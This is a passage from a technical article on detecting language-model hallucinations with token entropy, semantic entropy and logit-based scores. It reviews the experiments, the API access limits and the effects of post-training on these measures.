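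Sampling requires the model to write several answers. Ten samples of a 300-token summary add up to 3,000 tokens of extra text.

### Length, mean and maximum

An answer's total surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. If every token has a probability of 0.9, twenty tokens have a total surprisal of 2.1 nats and two hundred have 21. Ranking answers by their totals would mostly rank them by length, so both estimators divide by the number of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues do the same, but concede that this *length normalisation* has "little theoretical justification in the literature". It in effect assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is doubtful for summaries because every extra sentence could add something the source doesn't contain.

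The mean entropy of an answer can hide an uncertain token, like the invented date earlier, that the maximum would reveal. Five tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 nats have a mean of 0.5. If the model adds fifteen routine tokens at 0.1 each, the mean drops to 0.2, while the maximum stays at 2.0.

The maximum has the reverse problem of flagging too many long answers. Many tokens have high entropy for harmless reasons, such as being the first word of a sentence, and a long answer contains more of them. If each routine token independently has a 1% chance of exceeding 2 nats, a threshold of 2 nats on the maximum would flag 18% of 20-token answers and 87% of 200-token answers because of routine tokens alone. The mean works best for answers that are wrong throughout, and the maximum for short answers with one crucial name or number. For long answers, it is better to score each sentence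 or claim separately, which also lets the user see which parts to check.

### Temperature, vocabulary and the tokens that count

Before sampling, the software usually divides the model's raw scores by a *temperature* $\tau$, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. The entropy of the interest-rate example is 0.04 nats at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.39 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.85 at $\tau = 2$. Entropies at different temperatures are therefore not comparable. People usually compute entropy at temperature 1, whatever temperature the software used to write the text.

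Other sampling settings have a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but only from tokens that were both among the 50 most likely and in the *nucleus*, the smallest set of tokens that together hold at least 90% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 0.95, it is the only token in the nucleus and is always chosen. The samples then vary less than they would if drawn from the model's full distribution.

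Comparisons between models must also account for their vocabularies. The maximum entropy, $\ln|V|$, rises only from 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens to 11.8 for 128,000. The way a vocabulary splits words matters more. Suppose a model's distribution over possible years has an entropy of 2 nats. A year that is a single token has an entropy of 2, but if the vocabulary splits it into two tokens, the total is still 2 on average and the mean per token is 1. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another, even if they are equally uncertain.

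The mean also depends on which tokens are included. Punctuation, list markers and stock phrases such as "according to the document" tend to have low entropy and lower the mean. Leaving them out would give more weight to names, dates and quantities, but would require an extra step to decide which tokens to exclude.

Reasoning models make this choice harder because they write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the answer's context. If the reasoning ends with 1887, the model will probably write 1887 with almost no entropy, even if the reasoning in another run would have ended with 1889. On average over runs, the entropy of the answer given the reasoning cannot exceed its entropy given only the prompt, and it may be far lower. Including the reasoning tokens doesn't solve this, since many of them have high entropy only because there are several ways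 to work through a problem. Sampling the reasoning and the answer together several times, and comparing only the answers, captures the uncertainty.

### What current models expose

These calculations require access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the full distribution at every position. Users of closed models can see only what the company's API returns, which has usually been the log probabilities of the generated token and a few alternatives, up to 20 at OpenAI.

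Twenty alternatives are enough where the model is nearly certain and may be far too few where it is not. Let $H_K$ be the entropy sum over the $K$ reported tokens, $p_K$ the smallest reported probability and $r$ the probability that is missing. The true entropy then lies between two limits:

$$H_K + r\ln\frac{1}{p_K} \;\le\; H_t \;\le\; H_K + r\ln\frac{|V|-K}{r}$$

If 5% of the probability is missing, the smallest reported value is 0.002 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the missing part adds between 0.31 and 0.73 nats. The error is much larger in the birthday example. If each of the 365 equally likely dates were a single token, the top 20 would hold about 5% of the probability. Summing over them alone would give 0.32 nats instead of 5.9, making a pure guess look nearly certain. A detector that uses truncated probabilities should keep track of $r$, because its size shows when this happens.

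In 2026 even these partial distributions are hard to get from the strongest closed models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 returned log probabilities only with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so only GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return log probabilities. For the GPT-6.2 models, developers have to leave out the log probability options, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*.

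Some models have returned enough data to compute surprisal but not entropy. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user who surveyed several models found that GPT-5.2 reliably returned the log probability of the written token, but requests for two or more top tokens produced a server error.

Other companies also restrict log probabilities or temperature settings. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that this is intended for the 3.X models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, when called through OpenAI's software, Claude ignores requests for log probabilities, and Claude models from 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1. In DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the temperature setting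 has no effect.

When a closed model's token distributions aren't available, an open-weight model can score its text instead, which Pesaranghader and Li suggest as a proxy that takes little compute. The open model processes the same prompt and the finished answer and produces a distribution at each position. But the entropy of these distributions measures the open model's uncertainty, not the closed model's. If the closed model has learned an obscure fact that the open model hasn't, the fact will look like a guess. If the closed model invents a name, the open model's entropy just before the name shows only that a name was hard to predict there. The surprisal of that particular name may be more informative. The proxy makes more sense for checking whether a document supports the answer than for checking whether the answer is true, because both models have access to the document.

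Another substitute is to estimate probabilities from repeated answers. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often each token occurs in the sampled answers and in the answer under test. With $n$ tokens in total, it estimates the probability of a token as

$$\hat p(v) = \frac{\text{count}(v)+1}{n+|V|}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary of the collected answers. It then adds the probabilities of tokens with very similar meanings. A word that occurs in only one answer gets a low probability and so a high surprisal. These estimates ignore word order, however, so "France beat Canada" and "Canada beat France" get the same score.

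### From wordings to meanings

Repeated answers are more useful if one compares their meanings. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and is equally likely to write "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" or "Australia's capital is Canberra". The entropy over these four strings is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, the same as if the model were choosing among four cities with equal probability, but the entropy over their meanings is zero because all four give the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature*, measures uncertainty about meaning in three steps.

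1. The model answers the same prompt several times, with random sampling.
2. An algorithm groups the answers into clusters that share a meaning. It puts two answers together if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Another language model judges the entailment and takes the question into account, since the bare word "Canberra" entails nothing by itself.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$ are added up, and the entropy is taken over the clusters:

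$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x)$$

If one of the four equally likely answers were "It's Sydney", the clusters would have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the semantic entropy would be 0.56 nats. The entropy over strings would still be 1.39 nats. The remaining 0.82 nats is uncertainty about how to phrase the answer once the meaning is fixed. The entropy over strings is exactly the sum of these two parts, so semantic entropy can never exceed it when both use the same probabilities.

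In practice, Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities for the answers and rescale the cluster totals, because the normalised probabilities no longer add up to one. They also offer a *discrete* version, which sets $P(c\mid x)$ to the share of samples in cluster $c$. If seven of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on closed models that return no probabilities. It performed about as well as the full version in their tests.

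Ten samples give only a coarse estimate, though. An alternative answer with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples 60% of the time, and the discrete score is then zero if the other answers agree. The smallest nonzero score, when one answer in ten differs from the rest, is 0.33 nats.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect *confabulations*, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D.

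They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple math word problems. Each model answered 400 questions per set. For each question, they marked one low-temperature answer right or wrong and computed the entropy from ten other samples. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

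| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Asking the model worked better with larger models, so the methods might rank differently on today's much larger models. The trained classifier did worse on kinds of questions it had not seen in training. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

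These numbers are limited evidence about average token entropy as a test of support, for two reasons. First, the "entropy over strings" was estimated from the length-normalised probabilities of whole sampled answers, so the 0.691 is not a score for the average token entropy of one answer. Second, some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The experiment therefore measures how well semantic entropy detects false answers from memory, not whether it can detect text that a supplied document fails to support.

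The researchers also tested longer texts by having GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They labelled 150 claims from the biographies as true or false. A language model then turned each claim into questions that the claim might answer, because simply regenerating a sentence could change its topic, for example from the person's family to their career. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the score was the discrete semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 about them directly, but a version of the direct question did slightly better when the system was allowed to reject more than a fifth of the claims.

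### Cost, failures and later versions

Semantic entropy requires ten answers instead of the one needed for token entropy, plus entailment checks to group them into clusters. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, in both directions. Ten answers that all agree take 18 checks, and ten that all differ take 90. The biographies also require extracting the claims and writing the questions.

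The clustering can be too strict. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm put the two in separate clusters and marked a correct answer as a confabulation. Entropy over strings classified this case correctly.

A more serious problem is that semantic entropy misses confident errors. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten samples will repeat it and the semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for such errors. The entropy is also zero if a model with the misprinted Eiffel Tower brochure in its prompt writes 1889 in every sample, even though that date contradicts the brochure. Semantic entropy thus addresses one of the two failures of token entropy, hesitant supported text, but not the other,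 confident unsupported text.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs or apply it to single claims. Pesaranghader and Li describe a version that converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups answers whose embeddings are close. This replaces the pairwise checks with one short computation per answer, but answers with different meanings can have close embeddings. For example, an embedding model may well group KRAS G12C with KRAS G12D, two different mutations whose names differ by one letter.

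*Semantic entropy probes*, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimate semantic entropy without sampling multiple answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict, from a model's internal activations, the semantic entropy that sampling would have given. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the probes as a way to reduce the computation needed for the signal while keeping its quality. Because they require access to the model's internals, they can't replace sampling for closed models. SeSE, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, uses structural information theory instead and works on both open and closed models, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

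Scores called "semantic entropy" are not always comparable, even between benchmarks from 2026. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the discrete version and divides it by the log of the number of samples, so the score ranges from 0 to 1. *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights the samples by their probabilities and doesn't rescale the result. It also replaces the usual entailment model, which would not run on its authors' system, with another. Even with the same formula, a different entailment model can group the samples differently and so change the score.

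*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims without writing any questions. The model answers the same prompt 25 times, and an entailment model decides whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups, so it can't exceed $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. If 15 answers entail the claim, five contradict it and five do neither, the score is 0.95 nats. But if all 25 contradict the claim, the score is zero, the same as if all 25 had entailed it. The share of answers that fail to entail the claim would distinguish these two cases without further computation.

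## How well high entropy marks hallucination

Averaging the token entropies of one answer takes far less computation than sampling ten answers and comparing their meanings. In a 2021 experiment, 99% of the sentences with the lowest average entropy were faithful to their source, compared with 41% of those with the highest. But the model was small by today's standards, and in recent tests on language models, a wrong answer typically has a higher average entropy than a right one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

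### Captions and tables

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied models that describe a source, such as a photograph or a table. They count a word as hallucinated if the source does not support it, so their results concern unsupported text. At each step they divide the vocabulary into a set $S$ of suitable tokens and a set $U$ of unsupported ones, which splits the token entropy into two parts:

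$$H_t = \underbrace{-\sum_{v \in S} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)}_{\text{suitable tokens}} \; \underbrace{-\sum_{v \in U} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)}_{\text{unsupported tokens}}$$

If the software samples the next token from the model's distribution, the probability of a hallucination is the total probability of the tokens in $U$. Entropy does not necessarily rise with this probability. When ten suitable tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, the entropy is 2.30 nats and a hallucination is impossible. When one unsupported token has a probability of 0.9 and one suitable token has 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats and the probability of a hallucination is 90%.

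Even the unsupported part of the entropy is an unreliable guide. It is small when hallucination is very unlikely, but it can also be small when hallucination is nearly certain, because a single unsupported token with a probability of 0.98 adds only 0.02 nats. Whether entropy detects unsupported words therefore depends on how often models spread probability over several of them instead of concentrating it on one.

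The captioning models had high token entropy fairly often. Xiao and Wang trained three older designs and a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on a standard collection of captioned photographs. They checked by hand whether the verbs in 400 captions per model suited the pictures. The table gives the percentage of unsuitable verbs at each level of token entropy.

| Token entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
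|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 12.9 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| 3.2 to 4.0 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Above 4.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 43.8 |

The trend is clear, but the bottom row may be based on few verbs. The Transformer's 43.8%, for example, would result from 7 errors in 16 verbs. Most verbs in that row were correct, because entropy rises when a picture is hard to interpret, whichever word the model writes. One model wrote "motorcycle" with an entropy of 4.80 for a motorcycle covered in vines, and "cake" with an entropy of 5.29 for a picture with candles in the background.

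Xiao and Wang tested average token entropy on a different task, turning facts from Wikipedia tables into sentences. They ranked a model's sentences for 7,700 tables by average entropy and had annotators assess those in the top, middle and bottom 5%.

| Average token entropy | Faithful to the table | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.27 | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.83 to 0.89 | 78.9% | 87.3% |
| 1.83 to 3.74 | 41.3% | 46.0% |

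This is unusually direct evidence that average token entropy can track whether a source supports the text, but it probably overstates how useful the measure would be today. The comparison leaves out 85% of the sentences, where the differences in entropy are smaller. More than half of the high-entropy sentences were also not fluent, so a reader might have distrusted them anyway. Current language models usually write fluently whether or not their text is supported.

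### A search that avoids uncertainty

Xiao and Wang also used ensembles of five captioning models to divide the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. In all four designs, the epistemic part correlated more strongly with hallucinated objects (coefficients of 0.27 to 0.36) than the aleatoric part did (0.13 to 0.30), though all of these correlations are weak.

They then tried to prevent hallucinations by making the search for a caption avoid uncertainty. Ordinary beam search keeps the partial captions with the highest log probability. Their version subtracts a penalty for the caption's total uncertainty $u$:

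$$\text{score}(y) = \ln P(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the search avoid uncertain words more strongly. Because the epistemic part is much smaller than the aleatoric part, it needs a larger $\lambda$ to have a similar effect. These are the results for the BUTD model at the largest penalties tested:

| Penalty | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects | Generic captions |
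|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic, $\lambda = 80$ | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric, $\lambda = 4$ | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

Penalising aleatoric uncertainty pushed the model towards sentences that have low entropy whatever the picture, such as the useless and false "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Penalising epistemic uncertainty had much less of this effect, which fits the idea that epistemic uncertainty reflects gaps in the model's knowledge rather than the number of ways to describe a scene.

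The results for tables were less convincing. A moderate epistemic penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but with 100 sentences per setting this could easily be chance. Fluency fell from 92% to 83%. Doubling the penalty lowered faithfulness to 80% and fluency to 73%. The search also removed correct facts that the model was unsure of. For instance, a sentence about an athlete's score at the 2008 Olympics no longer mentioned the Olympics.

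### Eighty tests on language models

Villani and colleagues tested average token entropy and other detectors on ten language models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, and eight sets of questions, with up to 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. They counted an answer as a hallucination if another GPT model judged it inconsistent with a reference answer. The judge saw no source document, so the experiment tests how well the detectors find false answers rather than unsupported ones.

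Their own detector, the *Calibrated Entropy Score*, combines the mean and the maximum token entropy of an answer. It first pools the token entropies of many correct answers. The function $\hat F_0(z)$ then gives the share of these reference entropies that are at most $z$, and the score for a new answer is

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar H)\,\hat F_0(H_{\max})}$$

If 80% of the reference entropies lie below the answer's mean entropy and 99% lie below its maximum, the score is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.99}$, or 0.89. A version without labels pools all answers, right and wrong. This works as long as errors are rare, because a small share of wrong answers shifts $\hat F_0$ only slightly.

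Villani and colleagues prove that the test's error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that an answer's token entropies are drawn independently, from one distribution if the answer is correct and from another if it is a hallucination. They acknowledge that this assumption is not strictly true, and that no entropy test can work if the two distributions are the same.

The AUROC results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how much performance depends on the questions. The CES column is for the version without labels.

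| Questions | Average token entropy | CES | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches (NQ-Open) | 0.574 | 0.568 | 0.544 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.567 |
| Counting and comparing facts (DROP) | 0.606 | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.657 |
| Multi-step maths (GSM8K) | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.525 |
| Conversations (CoQA) | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.702 |
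| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.703 |
| Short maths problems (SVAMP) | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.767 |

Over all 80 combinations, the median AUROC was 0.652 for average entropy and 0.653 for CES. Answer length alone reached 0.562. CES did about as well as semantic entropy. In 80% of the combinations, it beat SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether an answer is consistent with other sampled answers. Semantic entropy had a much clearer advantage in the 2024 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, so extra sampling probably doesn't always improve detection.

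The AUROC values are low because token entropy differs little between hallucinated and correct answers. The median *Cohen's d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, was 0.19. If both groups followed bell curves, a random token from a hallucinated answer would have higher entropy than one from a correct answer only about 55% of the time. Averaging entropy over an answer removes some of the noise, and with 25 independent tokens it would raise the AUROC to about 0.75. The actual median AUROC is lower, which suggests that some answers have high average entropy for reasons unrelated to being wrong.

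Villani and colleagues argue that the shape of the entropy distribution carries information beyond its mean. After they subtracted each group's mean, a statistical test found a difference between the groups in all 80 combinations, up from 72 before. But the subtraction could have created this difference. Entropy can't go below zero, and many tokens in both groups are probably close to zero. If the means are 0.3 and 0.4, subtracting them moves those tokens to −0.3 in one group and −0.4 in the other, and the test then detects the gap. In any case, using the maximum as well as the mean raised the median AUROC by only 0.001.

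Even this small gain is uncertain. Villani and colleagues built the reference distribution from the same answers on which they tested the score, with no held-out set, and they chose the formula after comparing 44 variants. Their results for average entropy also match those for perplexity, a function of mean surprisal, to three decimals in every test on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. This is surprising, because Malinin and Gales found large differences between entropy and surprisal in translation. Villani and colleagues may have used the same quantity for both.

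### Locating the false words

A detector would be more useful if it could mark only the invented date or name in an answer. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, using 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the biographies into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941" or "strategic thinking", and used existing fact-checks to label each unit as hallucinated (here meaning false) or not. About 15% were hallucinated. They then ran the biographies through open-weight models to get the token entropies, and averaged these within each unit.

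With Llama-3-8B as the reader, entropy had an AUROC of 0.57. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, it flagged 86% of the hallucinated units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were hallucinated. Flagging every unit would have given a precision of 15%. These figures imply that entropy flagged about three-quarters of all units, including many accurate names. A larger reader rarely helped much.

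Part of the problem is that models tend to be most uncertain early in a sentence, while hallucinations are more common near the end. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Surprisal tends to fall over a sentence because it can begin in many ways, and each word, true or false, narrows down what can follow. In one biography, ChatGPT wrongly placed a footballer at a Ukrainian club, which made the name "Shakhtar Donetsk" easy for the reader to predict. The context includes the model's own earlier text, so an early error can make later errors look well supported.

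The best of the five scores, Focus, is designed to correct for this. It uses only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is, and adds some of the uncertainty of the earlier tokens the model attended to. Its AUROC was 0.78, but 62% of the units it flagged were correct, because it gives high scores to names in general.

ChatGPT's own probabilities might have given better results, since these entropies measure the reader's uncertainty and not ChatGPT's.

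### Questions with several good answers

High entropy is a false alarm when the uncertainty does not come from missing knowledge. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers an opinion question and spreads its probability over many phrasings, although all the sampled answers take the same position. Semantic entropy handles this case well.

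Semantic entropy does not help when a question has several correct answers with different meanings. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" could refer to women's football, men's rugby or men's cricket, and the answers are Spain, South Africa and Australia. A model that gives each country a probability of one third has an entropy of 1.10 nats. Its semantic entropy is also 1.10 nats, the same as for a model that is guessing among three countries.

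*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) offers a way to separate these cases. The method produces several clarified versions of the question, such as one for each sport, and gets the model's prediction for each. The total entropy then splits in the same way as it does for an ensemble, with clarifications in place of models:

$$\underbrace{H\big[\text{average prediction}\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average entropy given a clarification}}_{\text{remains once the question is clear}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement between clarifications}}_{\text{due to ambiguity}}$$

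If a model knows all three winners, the whole 1.10 nats comes from disagreement between its answers to the different clarifications, but if it is guessing, the entropy stays high even when the question names the sport. Disagreement here measures a form of aleatoric uncertainty because the question varies, whereas disagreement in an ensemble of models measures epistemic uncertainty. When disagreement is high, a system could ask the user which sport they mean.

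The method takes extra computation because the model has to answer every version of the question. It also works only when clarification can remove the ambiguity. A request to suggest a name for a cat has no single correct answer, however precisely the user describes the cat, so entropy would be high even though a suggested name can't be a hallucination. For requests like this, a detector does better to check only the factual claims in the response.

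### Confident errors

The opposite failure, a wrong answer with low entropy, is harder to fix because there is no warning. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, by Simhi and colleagues, reports such confident errors on questions the models could otherwise answer. To check whether these were just the random exceptions that any imperfect measure produces, the researchers compared the errors under two prompts, one written in the voice of a child and the other about two students taking a test.

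Mistral was often confidently wrong about the same trivia questions, even when the prompts had little in common. With certainty measured by the probability of the first token, its confident errors overlapped by 28% across prompts, compared with 5% for equally large random samples of its errors, which suggests that the confident errors were not random. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was about as confident in its errors as one with 9 billion, and sometimes slightly more so.

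A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), classifies false answers by whether the model knows the correct answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. A model counts as knowing an answer if it gives that answer consistently when asked directly. When models answered wrongly despite knowing the correct answer, they were certain of the wrong one in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the setting.

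The classification was tested by *steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering should help only if the model already contains the knowledge. It corrected up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge and fewer than 8% of the others. In some of the errors made despite knowledge, the model therefore probably still contained the correct answer in some form, although its output probabilities did not reveal the conflict. Probes trained specifically to find these confident errors did 1% to 5% better than general methods of reducing hallucinations.

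### How post-training changes entropy

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers put it through *post-training* before releasing it. They tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Both steps tend to lower entropy. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), instruction tuning reduces a model's entropy while increasing its log loss, the average surprisal on real text. Setting the temperature below 1 has the same two effects. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and that the outputs became more alike.

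Entropy can fall without becoming a worse detector. If post-training halved the average entropy of every answer, the AUROC would stay the same, and only the threshold would have to change. Detection gets worse if entropy falls by a larger proportion in wrong answers than in right ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes entropy better at detecting hallucination. In *Learning Dynamics*, it lowered entropy mainly on examples with high rewards. If those are the examples the model gets right, the change should help a detector. But in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the gap between the average probabilities of correct and incorrect responses narrowed when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, a method that scores several responses to the same question and rewards the better ones. A narrower gap suggests worse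 detection, although a gap in averages does not determine the AUROC.

The training objective affects both entropy and calibration. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO drove the average token entropy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, close to zero. A constraint that held the model near its starting point preserved much more entropy and kept the model better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.125. The paper's own method lets entropy fall moderately so that the model can still learn to reason better.

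*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the damage largely to incentives, since developers optimise accuracy and rarely measure calibration. It also cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user. When entropy is computed by feeding a finished answer back to a model, the prompt format could therefore change the score for the same text.

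Post-training can also improve a model's uncertainty estimates when developers reward better ones. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), reinforcement learning with targets based on entropy reduced the calibration error from 42% to 7% and raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82. On maths problems outside the training data, the error fell from 32% to 3%, but the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.67. These figures are for uncertainty estimates that the model learned to give, so they don't show that its token entropy became more informative.

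Token entropy still works in post-trained models. All ten models that Villani and colleagues tested had been through post-training, and the median AUROC of CES was 0.669 for the four GPT models and 0.642 for the six open-weight ones. However, none of the ten is a reasoning model, and reasoning models get the most reinforcement learning.

### What the token probabilities leave out

If a model makes a confident error about a fact it has learned, there may be signs of the conflict inside the model that don't appear in its output. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, each of which adds updates to a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The model uses the final hidden state to give every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Answers sampled from these probabilities can then be grouped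 by meaning. Liang and colleagues examined four places to look for uncertainty in this process: the individual updates, the hidden state, the token probabilities and the meanings of the sampled answers.

Each stage is computed entirely from the one before it, so information can be lost but not added. Summing the updates hides what each part of the network contributed. Normalisation discards the overall size of the hidden state, and the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. A loss is harmless if the discarded information is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

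To find out how much is lost in practice, Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict correctness. The first classifier used features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers, and each further one added features from the stage before. These are the AUROC results for two instruction-tuned models:

| Features up to | Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA |
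|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Individual updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

Using the model's internal states improves detection only slightly on average, and hardly at all on multiple-choice questions. The gains were larger where entropy is weakest, on questions the model answers confidently. When Liang and colleagues kept only those questions, all the classifiers did worse, but adding the hidden state to the token probabilities helped more than it did over all questions.

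The hidden state was also more useful in the instruction-tuned Qwen model than in the base model, where it raised the AUROC on trivia by only 0.004. Instruction tuning may have left information about correctness in the hidden state that no longer shows in the probabilities. Llama doesn't have the same large gap after instruction tuning, so this may be peculiar to Qwen.

Mean token entropy scored below the classifier based on token probabilities, so some of mean entropy's weakness comes from reducing the distributions to one average rather than from the distributions themselves. But the comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled answers and also had access to the 20 samples.

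### Detectors that use the raw logits

Some researchers have tried to use the logits before the softmax to recover part of the information that entropy loses, without training a classifier. Logits of 10, 8 and 8 for three tokens give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 0 and 0, and so the same entropy of 0.67 nats. If a model tends to produce larger logits in situations that were common in training, low logits could indicate an unfamiliar situation even when entropy does not.

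*Semantic Energy* defines the energy of a generated token as its negative logit. Like semantic entropy, the method samples several answers and groups them by meaning. It then averages the energy over each answer's tokens, adds up these averages within each group, and divides by the total number of samples. Lower energy is supposed to indicate a more reliable answer. When all samples agree, semantic entropy is always zero, but this method still gives different scores to different questions. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong.

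| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic energy, all | Semantic energy, samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, English trivia | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese questions | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B, English trivia | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

When the samples agree, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, so 0.59 to 0.67 is an improvement on no information at all. It isn't clear that the logits deserve the credit. Writing $z_t(v)$ for the logit of token $v$, the energy of the written token is

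$$-z_t(y_t) = \underbrace{-\ln p_t(y_t)}_{\text{surprisal}} - \ln\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_t(v)}$$

Only the last term contains information that the probabilities lack. Surprisal also varies when all samples agree, and it may account for some or all of the gain. The experiments compared semantic energy only with semantic entropy, so they can't separate the effect of surprisal from that of the last term. The level of the logits also need not mean anything, because ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, and adding a constant to every logit leaves these unchanged.

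*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026) compares energies from successive generation steps. It treats each logit as the unnormalised log probability of the whole text so far. The logit of the token just written should then equal the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits at the next step, because both are values for the same text. In real models they differ, and this difference, the *spilled energy*, tends to be larger for wrong answers.

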